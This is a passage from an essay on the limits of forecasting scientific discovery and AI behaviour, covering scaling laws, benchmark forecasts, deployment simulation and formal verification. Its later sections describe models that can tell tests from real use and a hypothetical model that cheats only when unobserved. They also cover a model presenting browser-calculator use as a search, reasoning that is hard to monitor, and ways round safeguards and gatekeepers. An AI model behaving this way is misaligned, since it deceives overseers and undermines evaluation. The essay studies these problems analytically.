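People knew quite a lot about the content in advance. They had the statement of the theorem, most of them believed it, and they had some idea of what a proof would be like. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that mathematicians were pretty sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge's account seems to support this. In it, Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas and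 calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. But Tao's description would have fitted many other proofs, and nobody could have used it to begin writing this one.

### Steamboats and telescopes

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI. Masullo had shown his work to colleagues months earlier. He says the proof is far from ready, so it is too early to say that two people proved the hypothesis independently.

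In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, reported in 1961 on 264 cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber. He argued that all discoveries are in principle multiple. When a discovery seems to have only one author, it is often because the others gave up once they heard that someone had got there first.

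If Merton is right, a forecaster might be able to predict a discovery from the state of a science without knowing anything about the scientists. Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 that contained much the same theory. Anyone who had read the essay and knew that Darwin was writing a book on the origin of species could have predicted the book's central idea. That forecaster would have had the idea, as (A) requires, but neither he nor Wallace would have simulated Darwin. This is good evidence against the strong conclusion, at least for ideas that a problem and the available facts point to. Besides working on the same problem, Wallace and Darwin had both read Malthus, and both credited him with helping them find the answer.

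Later critics thought the lists exaggerated how alike the discoveries were. Ogburn and Thomas counted "steamboat" as one invention with five claimants and "telescope" as one with nine. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that such names cover whole classes of inventions, and that two steamboats may have little in common except that both are boats powered by steam. Thomas Kuhn studied the discovery of the conservation of energy, which four scientists announced between 1842 and 1847, and found that at first they were not really saying the same thing. The economic historian Don Patinkin proposed counting only cases where the idea was each person's central message. By that standard, a writer who mentions an idea in passing, without seeing why it matters, hasn't discovered it.

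There is also a statistical objection to inferring that discoveries are inevitable. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people in blindfolds, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. The number of people who reach for a given apple then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one:

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The table compares this with Merton's cases.

| People who reach the same apple, or make the same discovery | Price's apples | Merton's cases |
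|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits closely except in the last row, yet it leaves 368 of the apples unpicked. The psychologist Dean Simonton concluded that chance alone can produce many multiple discoveries, even if no particular discovery is bound to happen. The fit shows that Merton's count is compatible with a world in which a large share of the ideas within people's reach never occur to anyone. But a fit to a single list doesn't prove that scientists work at random, and the historical record surely leaves out many forgotten people.

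Nobody used these lists to forecast anything. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton could recognise that two people had made the same discovery only because they already knew what the discovery was.

### Connecting what is already in print

Some forecasters look for discoveries that could be made by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb and white in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of articles rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and in 1989 a small clinical trial found that it helped some of them. His idea of connecting separate groups of articles came partly from Popper's account of objective knowledge.

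Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues automated this kind of search in 2019. Their program read 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, and represented each word by 200 numbers, so that words from similar contexts got similar numbers. They then ranked materials by how similar the numbers for their names were to those for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material could rank highly even if no abstract had called it thermoelectric.

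The researchers tested the method by repeating it with only the abstracts published before various dates. On average, a material in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years. One of the best modern thermoelectrics, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have ranked in the top five about four years before anyone published on its use as a thermoelectric.

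The program trained only on the earlier text, so later results could not leak in through its training data. A weakness of the test is that it counts a material as a hit if scientists later studied it, whether or not it turned out to be any good. Scientists tend to study materials that resemble ones they know, and the program's predictions may partly reflect this habit. When the comparison was limited to materials that already had a suitable electronic structure, the top 50 were only about three times as likely to be studied.

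A ranked list can contain a content prediction, but a limited one. "This compound is a good thermoelectric" is specific enough for a laboratory to act on. It is also a new idea if nobody has had it before, and the program produced it without anybody writing the options. But it is one of 50 proposals, most of which may be wrong, and the program can propose only compounds that the literature already mentions, for a use that already has a name. In 1800 it could not have proposed anything as a thermoelectric, because nobody had discovered the effect.

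The physicist Mario Krenn has applied a similar idea to whole fields. In 2023 he and his colleagues built a network of about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers on AI, linking two concepts whenever they appeared together in a title or abstract. They then tested how well different methods could forecast which unlinked pairs would become linked within a few years. Among about two billion possible pairs, some methods did very well at ranking those that later became linked above those that didn't. The best methods relied on features that people had chosen by hand, such as how many links each concept already had, which suggests that much of their success came from identifying popular concepts. In 2025 Krenn and Xuemei Gu used data from 21 million papers to forecast which new pairs would attract many citations.

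A forecast of this kind might be that someone will soon write about "graph networks" and "protein folding" together. It doesn't include what they will write, so it is closer to P1, the problem, than to TT, the tentative theory. Rescher noted a similar gap in his essay. We know that intellectual fashions will change, and a good deal about why, but we seldom know what the next one will be.

Newer systems are meant to supply the theory as well. In 2025 Google tested its "AI co-scientist" on a question that José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London had answered after years of work but had not yet published. The question was how certain pieces of DNA that build their own virus-like shells spread between very different species of bacteria. Within two days, the system produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched the group's finding: these pieces of DNA use tails from several different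 viruses.

This was a full content prediction, since the system stated what the scientists were going to publish. It fits (A), because the system had to produce the hypothesis to make the prediction. It counts against the strong conclusion, because a language model can hardly have repeated years of laboratory work in two days. But two things may have made the prediction easier. An earlier paper by the same group, which the system had access to, had already described such DNA taking tails from viruses. The scientists had also chosen the question, and a well-chosen question can narrow the possible answers a great deal.

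### Two versions of an abstract

Once an experiment has been designed, a forecaster only has to predict its result. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, tests this in neuroscience. Each question pairs an original abstract from a 2023 issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that has the same background and methods but an altered result. Guessing would pick the original 50 per cent of the time. The 171 human experts picked it 63 per cent of the time, and language models averaged 81 per cent by choosing the version with the lower perplexity.

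BrainBench shows two versions of a finding, one of which is true. If a finding has 20 details that could each go one of two ways, it has about a million possible versions. People therefore supplied nearly all the content, and the model only chose between the last two versions. That choice can still be valuable, because a laboratory deciding between two experiments would like to know which is more likely to work.

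Leakage is a serious worry because scientists often post their results online before a journal prints them. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. A small model that they later trained from scratch on neuroscience papers also did about as well as the human experts. The altered abstracts may also read slightly less naturally than the originals, which could let a model get some of them right without knowing any neuroscience. One reader of the forum post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests a useful check for memory, which is to give a model only a paper's title and authors, ask what it recalls, and compare its answer with the guesses of a model whose training ended before the paper came out.

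Unpublished results are a safer test of prediction, because a model can't have memorized them. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, with more than 105,000 participants in total. A typical experiment measured whether reading a certain message changed people's opinions. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so memory can't explain the success. However, the model tended to predict effects that were too large.

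In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas for solving the same problem would score better in tests. A specially trained version of GPT-4.1, with access to earlier papers, was right 77 per cent of the time, while models without that special training did no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, the trained system was right about 64 per cent of the time.

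In all of these studies, people had written the options or designed the experiment. The social scientists had thought of the message, and GPT-4 estimated how well it would work. Theories have always made this kind of prediction about experiments, and Popper never denied that it was possible.

Matching scientists' choices is a different skill from choosing correctly. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. On the 92 pairs kept, they estimate that human researchers agree with each other 77 per cent of the time. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers in 60 per cent of cases. Nobody carried out the proposals for this test, so it can't show whose judgement was better.

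### Experiments nobody had thought of

In a more demanding test, the AI system has to think of the experiments itself. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing the text to train a language model on, and kept them secret so that no answers could get into training data. A "researcher" proposes experiments one at a time, and a separate AI system writes the code and reports the results. The researcher can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt.

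One study compared how much computing time an expert and a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, although the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37). Hiding the scoring method on four of the problems cut the multipliers of two older models by about half. Good research often starts without a clear way to measure success, so the main figure probably overstates the models' research ability somewhat.

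A high score in this test means that the system made a small discovery. Opus 5.5 found its own solution by proposing experiments and learning from their results, rather than by predicting what a human expert would come up with.

The solutions weren't very original. Another AI model searched the literature and classified 540 of them. It found that most followed a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed a part substantially, and none contained an entirely new part. None of the human experts' solutions did either. Forty hours on one chip with a clear target may not require a radically new idea.

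Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 of the experiments, each from its description and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the typical change between one experiment and the next, so that 0.5 means an error half as large as a typical change. Always guessing the previous score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. The best models' errors are about halfway between the two.

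This result is relevant to argument (C) because each of these experiments is a long computation, and a model can often predict roughly how it will end without running it. So whatever happens inside the computation, its final score is not irreducible in the sense that only running the computation gives any idea of it. The score is a coarse feature, like the number of black cells in a row of Rule 30. The result does not show that a model could predict the trained network itself, with its millions or billions of internal numbers.

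### What would count against the thesis

None of this evidence contradicts (A). The forecasts of solar prices and of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't include the missing ideas. BrainBench gave the models the ideas to choose from. Tshitoyan's program and Google's system did state new ideas, but they created those ideas in doing so.

No experiment could contradict (A), because it is true by definition. Popper and Deutsch can defend it as logic, but they can't also present failed forecasts as evidence for it, since the forecasters of 1892 would have missed quantum physics whatever else was true about prediction.

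Evidence does bear on the larger claims that people attach to (A). Deutsch's ban on probabilities is too broad. Forecasters can give roughly accurate probabilities when an outcome depends on many small discoveries and they have tested their method on many similar cases. His warning is much more convincing for single events that could depend on a new idea from anywhere, such as the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

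The strong conclusion also fails, at least as a claim about all discoveries. It may still be true that nobody can predict the *particular* course of someone's creative work without a replica of that person, and this claim could be tested.

A test of (C) would have to use predictions of scientists' mistakes. A system that correctly predicts that a chemist will find a certain drug may have found the drug itself without considering the chemist. But there are far more wrong ideas than right ones, and the facts don't favour any particular wrong one. Suppose a system read the papers and notebooks of 100 scientists, then recorded in a sealed file which wrong ideas each would try during the next year and in what order. Guesses that fit every scientist in the field wouldn't count. If the system were right far more often than the scientists' closest colleagues, the result would count against (C), provided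 that nothing in the system's workings corresponded to the scientists' own reasoning. That condition would be the hardest part to check, because Krumm and Müller's clock shows how difficult it is to say when one process contains the steps of another.

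## How far the argument limits forecasts of advanced AI

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a mind of greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began by telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. An author can say that a character is a genius, but to put the character's brilliant idea on the page, the author has to think of it. This is argument (A), applied to what an intelligent being will do instead of what a scientist will discover.

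*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, opens with Vinge's account of the letter. It generalizes his lesson into the principle that we usually can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if we could, we would be that smart ourselves.

### Eight hundred points

Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers couldn't play nearly as well as it did, so they couldn't foresee its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat nearly everyone.

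Chess players can put a number on such an expectation. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) = 0.01, so E = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 99 points. A forecaster can say this without foreseeing a single move, or even knowing the rules.

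The formula also covers players who have never met. It is equivalent to E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400), so every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the expected ratio of the two players' scores by ten. If Ann outscores Ben ten to one, and Ben outscores Carla ten to one, Ann should outscore Carla a hundred to one. But every rating comes from games already played, so an untested program has no rating.

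Arbital calls our state of mind about a player like Deep Blue *Vingean uncertainty*. As a system becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

Confidence about a player's next move is separate from confidence about who will win. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which is best, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about both players' next moves, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably better than you realised if Deep Blue makes it, but a blunder if RandomBlue does.

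In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and always ends up in the hole. Another replied that the odds on each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up, but the odds on each of Kasparov's chess moves don't tell you that he will win unless you also know what he is trying to do. A third thought this was unsurprising, since a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody can say when the heating will come on. That seems right. We can predict the result because the driver and Kasparov choose their actions to bring it about, and the thermostat is built to do the same.

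Predicting what a system will bring about requires knowing its goal as well as its ability. If a friend driving you to the airport secretly wants to take you to the seaside, his skill as a driver makes it more certain that you will miss your flight. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they chose it, but a machine-learning system learns much of what it aims at during training, and its developers may not know exactly what it has learned. According to Arbital, some forecasts need only a rough idea of the goal. For example, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it carries electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for.

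Yampolskiy (2019) presents the principle as a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take. The proof needs a qualification, because a poor chess player can predict a deterministic chess program perfectly by running a copy of it. The principle still holds in this case because the person and the copy together play as well as the program, even though the person is no smarter than before. It fails in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves, so nobody can surprise them by playing better.

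### From small runs to large ones

Training a leading AI model is expensive, so developers would like to know what they will get before they pay for it. They use *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's loss to the amount of computation C that goes into training it:

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

Here c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. If b = 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the rest of the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

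These forecasts can hold across large increases in computation. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also reported predicting how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth.

The loss, like the trend in solar prices, is an average over many small things, which helps explain why it is so predictable. For the same reason, a good forecast of the loss leaves out much of what people want to know, such as whether the model will be able to find security flaws in a bank's software.

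Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to this gap in 2022. They listed abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and called them "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰:

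| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can rise steadily while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. A forecaster who measured p in small models could have foreseen the jump. But people who want a working program care about the second column, and forecasting it requires knowing roughly how many things must go right at once. That number isn't available for a task nobody has thought of setting.

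Later work has made forecasts of test scores more practical, though still less regular than forecasts of loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law relates accuracy on several popular tests to the training budget. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that as models grow, they get steadily better at some tasks, level off at others, and become worse at a few. It trains a small neural network on the records of many openly available models and uses the network to extend each curve. On 66 tasks, the network's forecasts of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual kind of formula.

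A scaling law also depends on developers continuing to train models in the same way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar amounts of initial training can differ greatly because of what developers do to them afterwards. It therefore estimates the best score that a given amount of initial training makes possible, rather than the typical one. That limit can change when somebody invents a better way to train. The reasoning model o3 did much better than GPT-4o with almost the same loss because OpenAI had learned how to teach models to reason using reinforcement learning. A forecaster in 2020 could have allowed for some such invention, but describing it in enough detail to use would have meant inventing it.

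### A test that ran out of problems

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The hardest are in Tier 4, and some of them would take a specialist several days. When Epoch announced the tier in July 2025, the best model had a score of 6.25 per cent, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a Manifold page where people bet play money on the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent of the problems, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026.

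Few people expected this. Even after GPT-5.4 Pro's result, bettors in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* market gave only a 4 per cent chance of a score of 90 or more by the end of 2026. Their central estimate was a little under 70.

A change to the test explains part of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 originally had a wrong official answer, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only 62 per cent on the old version. So the bettors may have underestimated the models and also assumed the test had fewer errors than it did. The revision doesn't explain the whole rise, though, because Astra scored well above Claude Opus 5 (73.2 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.0 per cent) on the same corrected problems.

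One surprise proves little about forecasters, and they had done rather well the year before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results for 2025 with the predictions of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI:

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, original tiers | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
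| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics, but their revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Some of them had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in computer security, because a high score suggests that a model is good at attacking computers. This was an ordinary misjudgement of what companies want, unrelated to the unpredictability of knowledge.

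Most of the recorded errors are underestimates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both experts and forecasters with excellent records had underestimated progress on three other tests. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra scored the forecasts she had made in January. She had given AI an 80 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July. She had given it only a 20 per cent chance of writing a paper that a top mathematics journal could publish, and by August she thought that AI had passed this "in spirit". She had also given it a 20 per cent chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests, which no AI had done. Overall, AI was reaching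 her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected.

Argument (A) explains rather little of this error. Forecasting a score on Tier 4 doesn't require solving any of the problems, and the people who wrote them already had the answers. The forecasters didn't know which improvements in training AI companies would make over the year. They could have been right without knowing this, as Farmer and Lafond were about solar panels, if the improvements had kept arriving at the old rate.

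### The worst query in 90,000

A company about to release a model also wants to know what it will do. In one respect this is far easier than predicting a scientist, because the company can copy the model and run the copy on any prompt, whereas nobody could copy Einstein. If argument (C) is right and predicting a process means running it, that is only a minor obstacle for a company that can run the model on its own machines.

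A test may contain a thousand queries while users send billions, so some dangers are too rare to appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked out a way to forecast them. A model that refuses a dangerous request a thousand times may still comply on a later attempt, so they estimate, for each query, the probability p that the model's answer will be harmful. They then measure how p rises from the worst query in a hundred to the worst in a thousand, and extend the trend. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by a roughly constant factor.

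For example, suppose −ln p is 12 for the worst query in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast continues like this:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst one | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 (forecast) | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 (forecast) | 0.63% |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a model that will almost certainly cause trouble from one that almost certainly won't. In their wider tests of the worst query, the method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, since it may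 lead a company to release the model.

This is a very pure occurrence prediction. The researchers named the harmful behaviour beforehand, down to the sentence or keyword they were looking for, and then forecast how likely it was to appear. They also assumed that real queries would resemble those in the test. A user who invents a new trick to get past a model's safeguards breaks that assumption, and a company can't test for the trick until one of its own people or models has come up with it.

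### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The company takes conversations that users had with an older model, deletes the older model's last reply, and has the new model write one instead. It counts how often the new replies contain misbehavior, then checks this forecast against real use after the release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

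In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report results for 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulating deployment predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while tests made of deliberately difficult prompts were right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed a lot, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

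The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The simulation used a perfect copy of the model but an imperfect copy of its surroundings. A simulation of Wiles that left out Flach's work would have gone wrong in the same way.

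OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, and a large service can send that many in a very short time.

### Asking the model

We could perhaps forecast a model's behaviour by asking the model itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested this by training one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second, stronger model on the same kind of facts about the first. In situations that had not come up in training, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match, even though it was given no facts about the change.

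The model may have predicted its own replies by running the process that produces them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that a model asked whether its reply to some question would begin with a vowel could work out the reply internally and check the first letter. Its rival, which has only seen examples, could not run that process and so would be at a disadvantage.

Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether models have any such advantage in predicting themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Song and colleagues that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, each learned from examples of its own behaviour and the other's. Each predicted the other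 as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed.

For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model or an outsider better predicts the model's behavior, because the outsider can run the model on a prompt and see how it replies. The model's predictions about itself would be more useful in situations too dangerous to try out, such as giving it control of a real power grid, but we would also need a reason to believe them.

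### When the model suspects a test

Running a model in a test is a good way to forecast its behaviour only if it would behave the same way outside the test. Many models can distinguish tests from real use. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified material from traditional tests as a test almost 100 per cent of the time, but classified real conversations as tests only 5.4 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model cheats in 2 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 95 per cent of test tasks, examiners will find it cheating in 0.05 × 2% = 0.1% of them. If it mistakes 5.4 per cent of real tasks for tests, it will cheat in about 1.9 per cent of real tasks, 19 times the rate the examiners would forecast from their results.

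In this example, the examiners are embedded predictors because signs of their presence reach the system and change its behaviour. Forecasts of a counterpredictive device fail for a similar reason, but the device defeats every announced forecast. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test defeats only the examiners it detects, so examiners can try to hide their presence. Replaying old conversations seems to hide it. GPT-5.2 classified the replayed conversations as tests 5.1 per cent of the time, about as often as it did real conversations.

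A company can replay a million old requests for help with spreadsheets, but it has no records of situations that haven't happened yet, such as people using a system far more capable than any they have had before. Examiners also detect some misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model was asked to evade monitoring.

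### Rice's theorem

Safety often doesn't require knowing what a system will do in each case. Train passengers don't need to know the train's speed at every moment if they know it can never exceed the limit. For a program, it may be enough to prove that it never deletes a file, whatever else it does. Such a proof would cover every input, including those nobody has thought of, and would hold even if the program could tell when it was being tested.

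*Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far we can automate such proofs. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have the property and others don't, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has it. The proof uses the halting problem. Take the property of printing the word "attack":

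1. Suppose a program called CHECK could read any program and always determine correctly whether it will ever print "attack".
2. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "attack".
3. Q gets as far as printing the word only if P eventually stops.
4. So by running CHECK on Q, we could find out whether P stops. This would work for every P, which Turing proved impossible.

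With small changes, the same construction works for deleting files or for any other behaviour.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for *all* programs, so we can still prove some programs safe. For example, a program that reads a whole number n and prints 2n will never print an odd number, because twice a whole number is always even. We can be certain of this for infinitely many inputs without running the program or knowing what anyone will type. A checker can also avoid this limit by answering "don't know" about some programs, and a cautious company could refuse to run those.

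Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle for language models either. A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to choose one token and then stops. If it can read at most ten tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of full length, and in principle someone could run it on all of them and inspect the results. No computer will ever do so because there are too many prompts, but the problem is still decidable. The theorem becomes more relevant when a model writes and runs programs, since it could in principle write any program.

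### Proofs about particular programs

Programmers call this kind of proof *formal verification*. Consider a program that copies a message into a space that holds eight characters. If it doesn't check the message's length, a longer message will spill into other parts of the memory, which is a classic way to break into a computer. Suppose the program first rejects any message longer than eight characters, then copies one character at a time and stops at the end of the message. It can never write to a ninth position, because that would require a ninth character. This proof relies on the program's structure, so there is no need to test individual messages.

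Arguments of this kind are much longer for real software. Specialists spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, and a computer checked every step of their proof. The proof rules out the kind of overflow just described, whatever requests other programs send. A program often has to be repaired before it can be verified, because a flawed program doesn't have the property being proved. Some proofs cover only inputs up to a set size. These can be much easier because there are only finitely many cases, and the guarantee is just as firm within that range.

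Nobody has written a comparable proof that a large language model will behave safely. One reason is that such a proof goes through software piece by piece, which works because programmers give each piece a definite job, such as checking the message's length. Training a language model produces billions of numbers, and nobody knows what most of them do, or whether they have separate jobs at all.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of very small neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 simple units that could be on or off, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Their program could exclude most of these in large groups, but the computation needed can still grow exponentially with the number of units. The largest language models are many millions of times bigger than these networks.

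The other reason is that nobody can state the property precisely enough to prove it. "Never writes outside these eight positions" has an exact meaning, but "never helps anyone build a weapon" depends on what the reader already knows, what she wants, and whether the instructions would work. Proving whether they would work would require a correct theory of chemistry as well as a description of the model.

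A more promising approach is to leave the network unproved and verify a small program around it. Suppose a model can act on a company's computers only by sending commands to a gatekeeper, which passes on requests to read files but blocks requests to delete them. The gatekeeper could be short enough to verify completely. We would then know that the model can't delete files through it, whatever the model thinks of. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes the same kind of reasoning for an agent that has to approve the design of a more capable successor. The agent can't list what its successor will do, so it has to reason about all the possible actions together.

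The gatekeeper guarantees only that it will block the actions on its list. It would let through an ordinary email that persuades an employee to delete the files herself. Proofs also assume that the hardware works as described. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a way to steal secrets by exploiting how processors predict which instructions they will need next. Even programs without memory errors were vulnerable, and proofs did not cover the attack because the usual mathematical descriptions of a processor left out this prediction.
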